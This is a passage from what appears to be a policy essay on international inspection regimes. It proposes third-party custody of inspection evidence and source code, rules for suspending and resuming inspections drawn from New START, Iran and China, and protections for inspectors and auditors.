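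Evidence could be kept where neither side can destroy it. Iran's camera recordings show the risk of leaving it with the country under inspection, because the agency never got them. With Cankaya's hashes, inspectors would at least hold proof of what the records ought to contain, and a country that had deleted its records would fail the check when inspections resumed. For telephone equipment, a third country could hold the source code, build tools and auditors' notes. Auditors could then keep examining the old product after a break in relations, but not its next update. Nobody has tried this with a rival's network equipment.

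*Agreements should include rules for suspending and resuming inspections.* New START let a party withdraw but had no procedure for suspension, so Russia suspended it on its own terms and the two sides had no agreed way to resume. The American deadlines in China worked better, partly because every company knew how to get off the list. An agreement could specify which visits resume first, perhaps those to the least sensitive sites, since inspectors in Iran returned to undamaged sites within months. It could also set rules for operators in the meantime, for example letting them keep running tested equipment but install only emergency updates.

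Agreements between governments should protect inspectors and limit the use of what they learn. The drone attack near Zaporizhzhia shows why inspectors need safe routes that both armies have agreed on. Russia and Iran both suspected inspectors of helping with targeting, so an agreement should forbid governments to use inspection reports for military purposes, although this would be hard to enforce. Governments can also punish commercial auditors for their findings, as China did when it blacklisted TechInsights. A promise not to do so would be easy to write, but it is uncertain whether a government would keep it in a crisis.
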